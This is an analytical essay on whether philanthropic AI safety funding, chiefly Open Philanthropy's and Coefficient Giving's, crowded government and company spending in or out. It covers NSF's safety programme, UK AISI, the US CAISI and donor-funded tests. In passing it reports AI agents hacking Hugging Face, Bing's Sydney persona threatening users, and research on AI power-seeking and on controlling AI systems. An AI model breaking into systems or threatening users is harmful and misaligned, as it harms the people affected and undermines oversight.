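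Coefficient Giving points to several grantees whose work reaches officials. The British government has cited Epoch AI's work, and Georgetown's CSET compiles data on AI investment and computer chips for policymakers. Companies often have little commercial reason to produce such data for the public, so there would probably be less of it without donors. However, officials' citations of a dataset don't show that it led them to spend money.

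Forecasts can have a more direct effect, because they specify in advance what should cause alarm. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which specialists and skilled forecasters estimated that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain tests. Within months, leading models had reached some of those abilities. A minister who had accepted the forecast would then have had a reason to spend more.

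Research can also show that a problem deserves less funding. Karnofsky noted that technical work might reveal promising ways to prevent accidents, making them look much less serious, and thought it would then be right to pay more attention to misuse. A government that learned of such methods might reasonably spend less on preventing accidents.

Even a clear danger may not be enough to bring in public money. After COVID-19, Open Philanthropy supported advocacy for stronger pandemic preparedness. Few officials can have doubted by then that pandemics were dangerous, and the campaign had early momentum. But Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* reports that most of the proposed funding was never authorised. Governments need votes to approve spending, and donors' evidence may do little to win them.

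### Making later programmes cheaper

Foundations can also lower the cost of acting for others. Suppose a testing institute is worth $50 million to a government. Developing tests and training staff would cost $40 million, and running the institute would cost another $30 million. The total of $70 million is too much. If a foundation has already paid for the tests and training, the government needs to spend only $30 million and goes ahead.

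The same $40 million from the foundation can have very different effects, depending on how much the government values the institute.

| Value of the institute to the government | Government spending without the foundation | Government spending with the foundation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $30M | $0 | $0 | None |
| $30M to $70M | $0 | $30M | Crowds in $30M |
| Above $70M | $70M | $30M | Crowds out $40M |

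Donors have paid for work that made later programmes easier to start. Besides Cybench, Open Philanthropy supported LAB-Bench, which helps evaluators check models for biological risks before release. It also supported Redwood Research's early work on controlling AI systems, which UK AISI now also studies. Private investors can also take over from a foundation. Theorem, which develops ways to verify that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit with Open Philanthropy's support and is now a startup backed by Y Combinator.

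Such examples fit both the second and the third row of the table. An institute that uses a free test might otherwise have had no testing programme, or it might have paid for its own test. Training is ambiguous in the same way, since a government that hires a graduate of a donor's programme might otherwise have trained someone itself.

Cheaper research does not necessarily lead to more spending. In the logarithmic version of the model, an actor paying alone spends the same sum whatever the price of research. If the foundation's work halves that price, the other actor buys twice as much research, even though the foundation has crowded in no dollars.

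### Matching and limits on one donor's share

The limits that many grantees set on any one donor's share of their budget can act like a matching offer from Good Ventures. If a group lets one donor supply at most a share *r* of its budget, each dollar from elsewhere allows that donor to add

r / (1 − r)

dollars. With a limit of one half, the match is a full dollar. With a limit of one third, it is 50 cents.

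Good Ventures matches another donor's gift only if it wants to give more than the limit allows. Suppose it can provide at most half of a group's funding, and other donors have given $6 million. If Good Ventures wants to give $10 million, it can give only $6 million, so another donor's $1 million lets it give $1 million more. If it wants to give only $4 million, the new gift doesn't lead it to give more and might even lead it to give less.

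A grantee's own limit on how much it relies on Good Ventures may be more credible than an ordinary matching offer. Andreoni describes how Kresge Foundation grants generally required recipients to raise money from others. In 2000, recipients' failure to meet their fundraising targets led Kresge to withdraw only 0.62% of nearly $108 million in pledges. Most recipients had met their targets, but Kresge also reportedly extended deadlines and coached those that struggled, so a potential donor could reasonably doubt that it would withdraw a grant. Good Ventures can't cover a shortfall for a grantee that refuses to depend on it, although a desperate grantee might relax its limit.

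Whether a match increases total funding depends on where both dollars come from. The other donor's dollar may be new to the field or diverted from another AI safety group, and Good Ventures' dollar may come from expanding its AI budget or cutting another grant. The table shows how much total AI safety funding changes when a group that has reached a limit of one half receives a dollar from another donor.

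| Where the other donor's dollar came from | Good Ventures expands its AI budget | Good Ventures cuts another AI grant |
|---|---|---|
| Outside AI safety | +$2 | +$1 |
| An AI safety group with no limit | +$1 | $0 |
| Another group that has reached the same limit | $0 | $0 |

The last row is zero because the group that loses the donor's dollar also loses a dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving offered no such breakdown in its 2025 appeal to other funders. At the time, it was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant sums to AI safety. People who seek such advice have often already decided to support the field, so a match may affect which group they choose more than how much they give. Good Ventures' dollars are more likely to be money the field would not otherwise have received, because Coefficient Giving has recently lacked grantmakers more than money.

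When an outside donor's gift unlocks money from Good Ventures, the donor has crowded in the foundation's funding. The reverse is also true only if the prospect of a match persuaded the donor to give.

Krasteva and Saboury (2018), in *Informative fundraising*, note that in recent field experiments seed money, which is given unconditionally, raised donations while matching did little. In theory a match should persuade donors better, because they can't free-ride on money that arrives only if they contribute. Krasteva and Saboury suggest that good but unfamiliar charities tend to ask for seed money because it helps them prove their worth, so donors associate matches with weaker charities. Well-known charities have less to prove and should do better with matches. By that reasoning, Open Philanthropy was right to fund unfamiliar organisations outright in the early years, and matching makes more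 sense for its established grantees now.

### Judging their own success

Much of the evidence that these grants influenced other funders comes from the organisation that made them. This is a problem with foundations in general, as Reich explains in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Customers can put a company out of business and voters can remove a politician, but nobody can vote out a foundation. Its grantees also have little reason to criticise it, because they depend on it for their next grant.

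Open Philanthropy's method made the problem worse. It accepted that it would sometimes fund ideas that had support from its staff's friends but from few outsiders. A funder that expects nine in ten projects to fail can also cite the one success in its favor, and critics can't use the failures as evidence against it.

Coefficient Giving has some safeguards. Its staff estimate a grant's chances of success in advance and check those forecasts later, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. It also publishes disappointments, such as the failed pandemic funding and its support for altering mosquito genes to fight malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. In 2016 it acknowledged that its historical examples might suffer from survivorship bias (counting the successes and overlooking the failures), but said it had not drawn them from a huge number of possible cases.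 Independent scrutiny would be more convincing, but there has been little money for it. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 for a study of Open Philanthropy's record.

The best answer to the objection is that other people made some of the decisions that count as successes. National institutes used Cybench, and the Nobel committee honoured David Baker, whose laboratory Open Philanthropy began funding in 2017, when using machine learning to design proteins was still unproven. Such decisions are good evidence that the work was useful, but much weaker evidence that the grants were necessary or that anyone else spent more because of them. Baker was already a leader in the field and might have found the money elsewhere.

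A better test would compare similar projects that Coefficient Giving narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected. If most of the rejected projects soon won money from governments or companies, its grants were probably replacing what others would have paid. If the rejected projects closed while the accepted ones went on to attract public money, the case for seeding would be much stronger.

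## The case that philanthropy made little difference to what others paid

For most of the field's first decade, governments and companies may have cared so little about the dangers of advanced AI that they would have spent almost nothing on safety research with or without Open Philanthropy. When they did begin to fund it, they may have been responding to ChatGPT, public alarm and their own commercial needs.

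### Little to crowd out

If governments and companies had stand-alone amounts near zero, there was almost nothing to crowd out, however dominant Open Philanthropy was.

The best early record of how officials rated the risk comes from 2016, when the White House asked for views on AI and then published a report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces long extracts from both the submissions and the report. The report put AI with the full range of human abilities at least decades away and concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It recommended some research on longer-term capabilities, but held that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. Officials who thought this way would not have spent much more even if someone had convinced them of the danger,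 so donors in 2016 would have struggled either to attract government funding or to discourage it.

The officials knew of the research. Their report discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of open problems by researchers at Google and elsewhere, and cited a paper from MIRI, which was funded by donations. President Obama said in an interview that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats, and that later generations would see general AI coming over three or five decades. That is a reason for the government to wait regardless of who else funds the research. Obama concluded that it would be prudent to watch for signs of progress. He also mentioned talking to Elon Musk, one of the field's early donors, but did not suggest that private donors were taking care of the problem.

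Most of the submissions MIRI selected were no more alarmed. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. The main association of AI researchers said most of its field was sceptical about superintelligence, although it wanted someone to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. But a respondent from Boeing warned of "ominous consequences" from general AI, and Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding so that researchers could start early on aligning AI with its users' values. Business groups had a motive to play down dangers that might lead to regulation, so their submissions may understate what executives privately believed.

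In one submission, the Niskanen Center, a think tank, came close to arguing that private money makes public money unnecessary. It told officials that private ventures were already addressing even the more speculative concerns, and cited OpenAI, then a nonprofit, as evidence that the private sector was ahead on these issues. But it also said that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction, so an official persuaded by the whole submission would have seen nothing worth funding, with or without private money.

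Britain fits this account less well. In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* said that ministers took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously, and promised to assess it. The strategy set no budget for this work, although the same chapter mentions £1 million for research on data trusts, which are arrangements for managing shared data. Ministers who worry about a risk but set aside no money for it may have a low stand-alone amount, but they may also be leaving others to pay.

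The leading AI companies are another exception. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Near-zero valuations are therefore most plausible for the American government and the rest of industry.

### Spending that followed events

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The British government announced a taskforce on such models in March 2023 and gave it £100 million on 24 April. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* mentions ChatGPT in its opening lines and gives mainly economic reasons for the funding. The government said that wide adoption of these systems might triple national productivity growth, and it wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities. Safety mattered largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they didn't trust.

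The alarm came later. The National's *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe* (2023) reported a harder tone from the prime minister on 19 May, and five days later he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) quoted Matt Clifford, who was advising on the taskforce, as saying that people did not yet know how to control these models. In *Is the government’s approach to AI hardening?*, Hayward (2023) wrote that the government had favoured light regulation in March but changed its message as scientists issued apocalyptic warnings and the public panicked about ChatGPT. In September ministers renamed the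 taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

These dates suggest that ChatGPT itself, and the hope of profiting from such systems, explain the £100 million better than fear does. Ministers had committed the money before the warnings peaked. Research by donors' grantees is also unlikely to explain the sum, because the government justified it by economic growth. The warnings may explain why a fund for adopting AI later became one mainly for testing it.

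OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and politicians responded quickly. By the end of the month, Republicans in Congress were moving to restore money and staff to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which they had earlier voted to defund, according to Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026). In August a Democratic congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 24 October Britain promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million amid growing concern over security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

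The break-in and the money are less closely linked than the dates suggest. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) shows that on 25 June, before the break-in, a House committee had approved a bill to authorise funding for the American testing institute, CAISI. Britain announced its £120 million just before a scheduled budget, when governments usually announce such funding. That money was part of a package of about £600 million whose largest share went to biosecurity, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), and the break-in had nothing to do with biology. In the United States, the money was for cyber defence, and CAISI's allocation had not grown by November. Incidents seem to explain the timing of political attention better than the amount of research funding.

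### Safety as a by-product

AI companies may have had a different reason to ignore what donors did. Much of their safety work lowers risks for everyone, but it also makes a product that customers will pay for or reduces the chance of a lawsuit. Economists call such benefits joint products because one activity produces them together. A company may do the work for its own benefit whatever donors fund, just as a farmer who raises sheep for meat will go on producing wool even if a charity starts giving wool away.

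Companies saw early that safety research could improve their products. X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, told the White House in 2016 that the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were the right ones to work on to make products better and safer. One of them was a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it. Customers would return such a robot whatever they thought about human extinction, so its manufacturer would have a commercial reason to fix it.

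The voluntary contribution model can include joint products if the company's payoff has an extra term:

p ln g + v ln G − g

Here *p* measures the commercial benefit that only the company's own spending, *g*, can bring. The rest of the formula is unchanged. A company acting alone would now spend *p* + *v*.

A company with a *p* of $20 million and a *v* of $10 million would spend $30 million alone, the same as the company in the earlier example. If the only other funder is a foundation that wants total spending of $100 million, the foundation gives about $78 million and the company still spends about $22 million, so the foundation crowds out only about $8 million. If the company had no commercial motive and valued the shared research at the full $30 million, the foundation would crowd out all of the company's spending. With the commercial motive, the company never spends less than $20 million,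 however much the foundation gives.

That floor exists only where a grant cannot supply the commercial benefit. A foundation will not train a company's chatbot to be polite, so the company has to pay for that itself. But a company that can download a donor-funded test of a model's hacking ability may not build its own. Joint products therefore protect some kinds of company spending from crowding out much better than others.

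What companies publish mostly fits this pattern. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assessed how much each kind of work would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its systems more useful. Thirty-one papers were about better ways of training models on human feedback, which make chatbots much more helpful, and ten were about robustness, which means keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar situations. Microsoft had seen what neglecting robustness could lead to when an early version of its Bing chatbot took on a persona called Sydney and threatened users.

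Work with less commercial value was scarcer. Only three papers dealt with power-seeking by AI systems, and curbing it could make autonomous systems less useful to customers. For one paper, researchers built "model organisms", systems made to misbehave so that they can be studied. No paper covered the dangers of several AI systems interacting.

Commercial motives don't fully explain companies' safety research. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, produced 19 papers, although it benefits a company only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of them, and the study suggests this may be because of the company's values and history. Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of spending, because companies keep some work secret, especially on robustness, where publication could help attackers.

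The gaps are ambiguous too. None of the 80 papers was about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers, a subject that Redwood Research was studying with Open Philanthropy's money. The companies may have been leaving this work to Redwood, or their models may not have been capable enough to need it yet. Control was not among the three areas where the study predicted that companies' incentives would stay weak: model organisms, interacting systems, and designs that are safe from the start.

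### Who interpreted the events

Defenders of the donors can accept most of this and still reply that governments needed someone to interpret events for them. In April 2023 the British government treated ChatGPT mainly as an economic opportunity, but by October it was treating the same technology as a possible threat to humanity. In *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's warning and said that leaders had a responsibility to act when the biggest developers were worried. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* records that Open Philanthropy had given the Center $4.0 million that April, so Sunak was using a donor-funded group's words to explain why he was acting.

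This is suggestive, but the one-sentence statement cost little to produce, and its authority came from the hundreds of experts who signed it. Sunak also relied on warnings from the companies, which had their own reasons to issue them.

Donors may have had more influence over who was ready to respond. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to set safety standards and require independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Rounds had earlier hosted a donor-funded Horizon fellow, and a senator who has already had expert help knows what to ask for when something goes wrong. But by then the concern had spread well beyond the offices that had hosted fellows. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also used warnings of existential risk to support his inquiry into OpenAI (Kapko, 2026,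 *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

Donors could also have affected the safety work that benefits companies commercially. Some of this work is worth paying for only because a law requires it. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, which gives companies a reason to develop evaluations. If donor-funded policy groups helped bring about such rules, some commercial spending that looks independent of philanthropy may be a result of it.

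Proof that ChatGPT was necessary for the increase in spending would not show that donors made little difference, because both could have been necessary. Suppose a government would spend $5 million on safety research without ChatGPT, whatever donors had done beforehand. After ChatGPT, it would spend $30 million if there had been no donors, and $60 million if donors had already trained researchers and built tests. Removing ChatGPT would therefore reduce spending from $60 million by $55 million, and removing the donors would reduce it by $30 million. Those effects add up to $85 million, which is more than the total increase of $55 million, because $30 million of that increase required both causes.

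The case that philanthropy made little difference therefore depends on how governments would have reacted to ChatGPT without donor-funded researchers to consult. Britain's first response, the best available hint, suggests that governments would have provided the money anyway, but might have spent more of it on adopting AI and less on studying its dangers.

### What each account predicts

Several facts that seem to favour one account fit another just as well. A surge of public money after a frightening incident is what we would expect if government funding were independent of philanthropy, but it could also reflect Open Philanthropy's work preparing people for such a moment. Similarly, companies may avoid a subject because donors already fund it, or donors may have chosen it because companies had no interest in it. The last column of the table marks where the predictions overlap.

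| | Donors deterred others | Donors seeded others' spending | Donors made little difference | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Others start late, or when donors leave gaps | Others start once donors' projects have produced results and trained people | Others start soon after major events | Poorly. A surge after an event also fits seeding |
| Kinds of research | Others avoid what donors fund | Others take up what donors started | Others fund what serves their own aims | Partly. Avoidance fits both deterrence and independence |
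| People and tools | Others use donors' people and tools instead of paying for their own | Others use them in programmes they would not otherwise have started | Others mostly find or build their own | Partly. Heavy use fits both deterrence and seeding |
| Philanthropy rises | Others spend less than they would have | Others spend more, after a delay | No change | Yes, if nothing else changes at the same time |
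| Philanthropy falls | Others spend more | Existing programmes continue, but fewer new ones follow | No change | Partly. Seeding and independence look alike at first |

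## What governments paid for, and what led them to it

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, appears to have helped pay directly for only one of the main government programmes for AI safety research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which gives research grants to American universities, opened this small programme in February 2023.

### The National Science Foundation's partnership

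NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered universities and nonprofits $20 million over two fiscal years and named Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million of this, so the public share was $15 million.

The programme funded research on keeping systems that learn from data safe in conditions their designers did not foresee. Researchers could work on detecting abnormal behaviour, on reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, or on systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. NSF would not consider proposals whose safety benefits came mainly from better performance on ordinary tasks. Companies already have a commercial reason to pay for such work, so the rule kept the money for research that had fewer other funders.

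NSF kept control of the grants. Four of its officers managed the programme, and employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The donors had earlier influenced the choice of subject, since NSF described the programme as building on goals the three organisations shared.

NSF had made its first awards by December 2023, when *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) announced two grants to members of a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. NSF spent $10.9 million on 11 projects in that round. At least six dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous machines. For example, a University of Virginia team planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations. A Harvard project to provide mathematical assurance that generative AI would behave as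 intended was closer to Open Philanthropy's main concern.

This mix of projects affects how much the donors gained from the partnership. Suppose NSF would have spent nothing on the subject without them, so that their $5 million produced $20 million of research. If only a quarter of that research was relevant to advanced AI, they got $5 million worth of what they wanted, which they could have funded alone. The partnership was better than funding the work alone only if the relevant share was higher, or if NSF's name attracted professors who would have ignored a foundation's call for proposals. Karnofsky had wanted to interest such people in the subject since 2016.

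The donors' effect on public spending depends on what NSF would have done without them. If it had no plans for such a programme, the donors crowded in $15 million. If it was going to spend $15 million anyway, they made no difference, and if it was going to spend the full $20 million, they crowded out $5 million.

The first possibility seems most likely. According to GovCIO Media, NSF spent more than $800 million on AI in the 2023 fiscal year, so its own contribution to the safety programme was less than 1% of its AI spending. An agency with that much money did not need $5 million to start a programme it already wanted. The donors' interest may have done more than their money to put the subject on its agenda. NSF's call appeared three months after ChatGPT's release, but a joint programme with a private foundation probably takes longer than that to arrange, so planning probably began before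 the release.

Even so, $15 million of new public money for the programme might not have meant $15 million more for safety research. NSF could have taken it from other AI grants. Several winning projects came from control engineering and formal verification, which NSF also funds in other ways, so some winners might have done similar work with a different NSF grant.

NSF also planned only two rounds of the programme, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and has since archived the call. If the partnership had permanently changed NSF's priorities, the agency would probably have continued the programme with its own money. NSF may be funding similar research under other headings, but the partnership looks more like temporary cost-sharing than the start of lasting public funding.

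### Britain's taskforce and institute

In April 2023, two months after NSF's call, the British government committed £100 million to its taskforce on advanced AI, without a philanthropic partner. This was more than eight times NSF's own share. ChatGPT and the hope of economic growth explain that decision better than philanthropy does. Donors had more influence over the people who later shaped the taskforce's work than over the decision to fund it.

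The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government's June 2025 settlement gave the institute £240 million to study advanced AI, build research infrastructure, and develop and test ways of reducing the risks.

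That sum was not a large increase. DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four, to maintain its current operations. With inflation at 2%, the final year's £60 million would be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices, a real cut of about a sixth. DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation over the same period.

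Although philanthropic spending was rising when the cut was planned, the cut is weak evidence that the government was relying on donors, because ministers settled the £240 million in the middle of 2025, before they could have seen how far Coefficient Giving would expand. They then changed course, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute's testing and research. If the Treasury spreads that evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, two-thirds more than DSIT had planned. Ministers added this money when Coefficient Giving was expanding rapidly and a government inclined to free-ride would have had more reason than ever to save its own.

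The Treasury's reasons help explain why it didn't. It argued that Britain would benefit economically from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand new threats, and that better protection would give investors confidence. It also wanted to make Britain less dependent on other countries, which a grant from an American foundation could not do.

Most of the package was for national defences. The Treasury listed £415 million under AI security, of which £295 million was for protection against biological and cyber threats. It included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological dangers and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Unlike alignment research, these projects will mainly benefit Britain.

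Philanthropy's contribution to AISI is easier to see in the institute's staff than in its budget. BlueDot Impact, which Open Philanthropy supported, has taught people who now work there. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* lists Jade Leung as the institute's chief technology officer in early 2026. Leung had previously worked at OpenAI and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that donors have supported. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The government therefore recruited from charities, companies and its own security services, and it would still have had candidates without the charities, though fewer.

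### Grants for researchers outside government

AISI also funds outside researchers. It launched its largest programme for this, the Alignment Project, in July 2025, and foundations and companies joined the project. The order is usually the reverse, with foundations starting a project in the hope that governments will join.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and two British public funders among the original partners. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund were among those that joined later. The later partners helped to bring in another £12 million, nearly half of it from OpenAI, which raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it contributed $7.5 million because no single organisation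 could make sure advanced AI was safe and beneficial, and because it wanted to support ideas from outside the leading laboratories.

AISI does not name Coefficient Giving among its partners, so Britain assembled a large alignment fund without the field's biggest donor, although several smaller donors took part. Public money seems to have attracted private money here, but the partners may have diverted some of their £12 million from other safety grants.

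The programme received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. The number of applications suggests that Coefficient Giving's expansion had not used up the supply of researchers who wanted to work on alignment, though not all of the proposed projects were necessarily good.

Some winners came from fields that donors had rarely funded. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also received a grant. It is designing a system that assesses hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own.

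Some of these grants went to researchers in other countries, so Britain was also paying for a global public good. It acted more like a foundation than like a state that considers only its own citizens. Sharing the cost probably helped, because a minister can more easily defend a British contribution to research at Stanford when American companies and other governments are contributing too.

AISI moved into alignment while donors were expanding their funding of it. This counts against the claim that philanthropy deterred governments, because officials who were avoiding what donors already funded should have chosen alignment among the last. It fits better with the claim that philanthropy seeded government funding, since there were few alignment researchers to fund in 2015 and donors spent the following decade helping to train more. AISI could also have acted independently of donors, because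 AI had become much more capable by 2025 and the problem much harder to ignore.

AISI's smaller Challenge Fund had a narrower purpose. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that it offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 for work on problems such as the misuse of AI and the failure of critical systems. The government hoped the research would strengthen national security and make the public confident enough to adopt AI. It had given much the same reasons for the taskforce, and they had little to do with donors' worries about human extinction.

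Britain also has a public agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), to back ambitious research that may well fail, the kind of risk foundations claim as their speciality. Its Safeguarded AI programme seeks mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. DSIT plans to give ARIA £220 million in 2026–27, rising to £400 million by 2029–30, for all its programmes, including Safeguarded AI.

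ARIA weakens Reich's argument that we shouldn't expect governments to take such risks, because it shows that public officials with enough freedom can also choose a speculative safety project. But ARIA began work only in 2023, after donors had supported the field for years, so its choice is weak evidence of what a similar agency would have done in 2015.

### The American institute

The Biden administration announced an American AI safety institute in late 2023 and set it up at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. ABC News reports that it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

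The institute's budget has stayed small. The congressional agreement for the 2026 fiscal year, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement and allowed it to spend up to $10 million of that through the institute. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House urged their colleagues to fully fund NIST's AI work the following year, mainly to maintain America's edge in the technology.

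*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration's request for the 2027 fiscal year would raise the institute's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. The same administration had spent months attacking the donors behind AI safety. If those donors' support had made the whole subject politically impossible to fund, the administration would hardly have singled out the institute for an increase in a shrinking budget.

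The request gave reasons that a critic of those donors could accept. The institute was to speed up American innovation, promote American AI abroad and help the United States dominate foreign competitors. It would test commercial systems for dangers involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and study the most advanced Chinese models. These aims would justify much of the testing that safety advocates want. The request came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in cannot explain it.

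Congress has moved more slowly. Roll Call reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill that would make the institute permanent by law. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a broader draft that Obernolte released with the Democrat Lori Trahan in June would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Such a law would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

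Donors had helped develop the expertise that the US AI Safety Institute used. In 2024 the institute appointed Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, as its head of AI safety. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists among the grantees of both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Through appointments like this, the government gained experienced staff without paying to build the field itself, but Congress still gave the institute little money.

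### How much of the money pays for research

Governments often announce a single sum for research, testing, advice to ministers and the staff who keep an institute running. The table separates these as far as the budgets allow. It leaves out Safeguarded AI, which has no separate line in DSIT's plans.

| Programme | Public money | Private money | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's safety programme | $15M over two years | $5M from Open Philanthropy | University research |
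| Alignment Project | At most £21.4M | £5.6M from OpenAI, plus other partners' shares | Outside research |
| AISI's Challenge Fund | £5M | None announced | Outside research |
| AISI as a whole | £60M in 2026–27 | Not part of this budget | Research, testing, infrastructure and administration |
| US institute | Up to $10M in fiscal 2026 | Not part of this budget | Mostly testing and standards |
| NIST's other AI work | At least $45M in fiscal 2026 | Not part of this budget | Research and measurement, much of it unrelated to catastrophic risks |

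The rows overlap because AISI probably pays for its grants out of its own budget. The public contribution to the Alignment Project is at most the £27 million total minus OpenAI's share.

The first three rows add up to at most about $50 million of public money for outside research, spread over several years. Coefficient Giving committed $157 million to technical research in 2025 alone. Donors therefore still pay for most AI safety research outside companies and government institutes, even though governments now spend substantial sums on the subject.

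AISI's own research narrows that gap, adding about $40 million a year if we assume that half of its budget pays for research. The line between research and testing is hard to draw, though. Inventing a way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities is research, while using that method on the next ten models is testing.

The division of labour is what one would expect if each side pays for what it most wants. A government has more reason to fund an institute that can handle its secrets than to fund published theoretical research. The two programmes that did most to produce shared knowledge, NSF's and the Alignment Project, were also the ones in which governments had private partners. There were so few programmes that this may be a coincidence. Officials might also refuse private money for sensitive testing simply to protect their independence.

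### The tests that donors paid for

Cybench, the hacking test, and LAB-Bench, its counterpart for biological risks, have become Open Philanthropy's main examples of governments building on its work.

Coefficient Giving says national AI safety institutes have adopted both tests. It describes the tests being used in evaluations before a model's release, which companies also run, but doesn't name an institute or a particular evaluation. The claim is plausible because both tests are well suited to an institute's work, but it comes from the organisation that paid for them and doesn't show how heavily any government relies on them.

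Even heavy use of donor-funded tests would have little effect on total public spending on AI safety in the short run. Suppose a test like Cybench costs $1 million to build, which is a tenth of the American institute's yearly budget but only a little more than 1% of AISI's. If a donor pays for the test, the American institute can spend that $1 million on something else, such as staff to run it, and will still use its whole allocation.

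Congress could later give a smaller budget to an institute that gets its tests for free. The request for $28 million suggests that the administration did not reason this way. The savings also will not last, because the tests will go out of date.

AISI's work on AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered with Open Philanthropy's support, is a better example of a government following a donor than the use of a free test, because AISI has to pay scientists to continue a line of research. Some British public money is now going to a subject that philanthropy helped to create. But DSIT had fixed the institute's budget in advance, so the control work probably displaced other AISI projects, and the donors changed what the institute studied more than how much it spent.

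### From the British institute to Resolution

People such as Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, have also moved the other way, from government to philanthropy. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Irving's nonprofit, Resolution, was created in June 2026, and its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving was announced in early July.

Resolution says the grant was confirmed only six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving. NSF had given applicants three months just to write their proposals, for projects worth at most $1.5 million each. Governments have good reasons for being slow, including fairness to other applicants and outside review of the science. But the delay will matter a great deal to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, as Resolution thinks possible.

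The full $160 million is almost exactly equal to the £120 million that the Treasury added to AISI's budget three months later. The $108 million (about £80 million) that Resolution will receive without conditions is more than AISI's whole budget for 2026–27, although Resolution may take several years to spend it. A private donor can now create an organisation comparable in size to AISI, the world's best-funded government institute.

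Whether this weakens the state depends partly on who follows Irving. Resolution promises to pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, but it won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff, so it is more likely to attract people from universities, charities and government than from those companies. Civil service pay scales make it hard for AISI to offer more, so a bigger budget would not necessarily keep its scientists.

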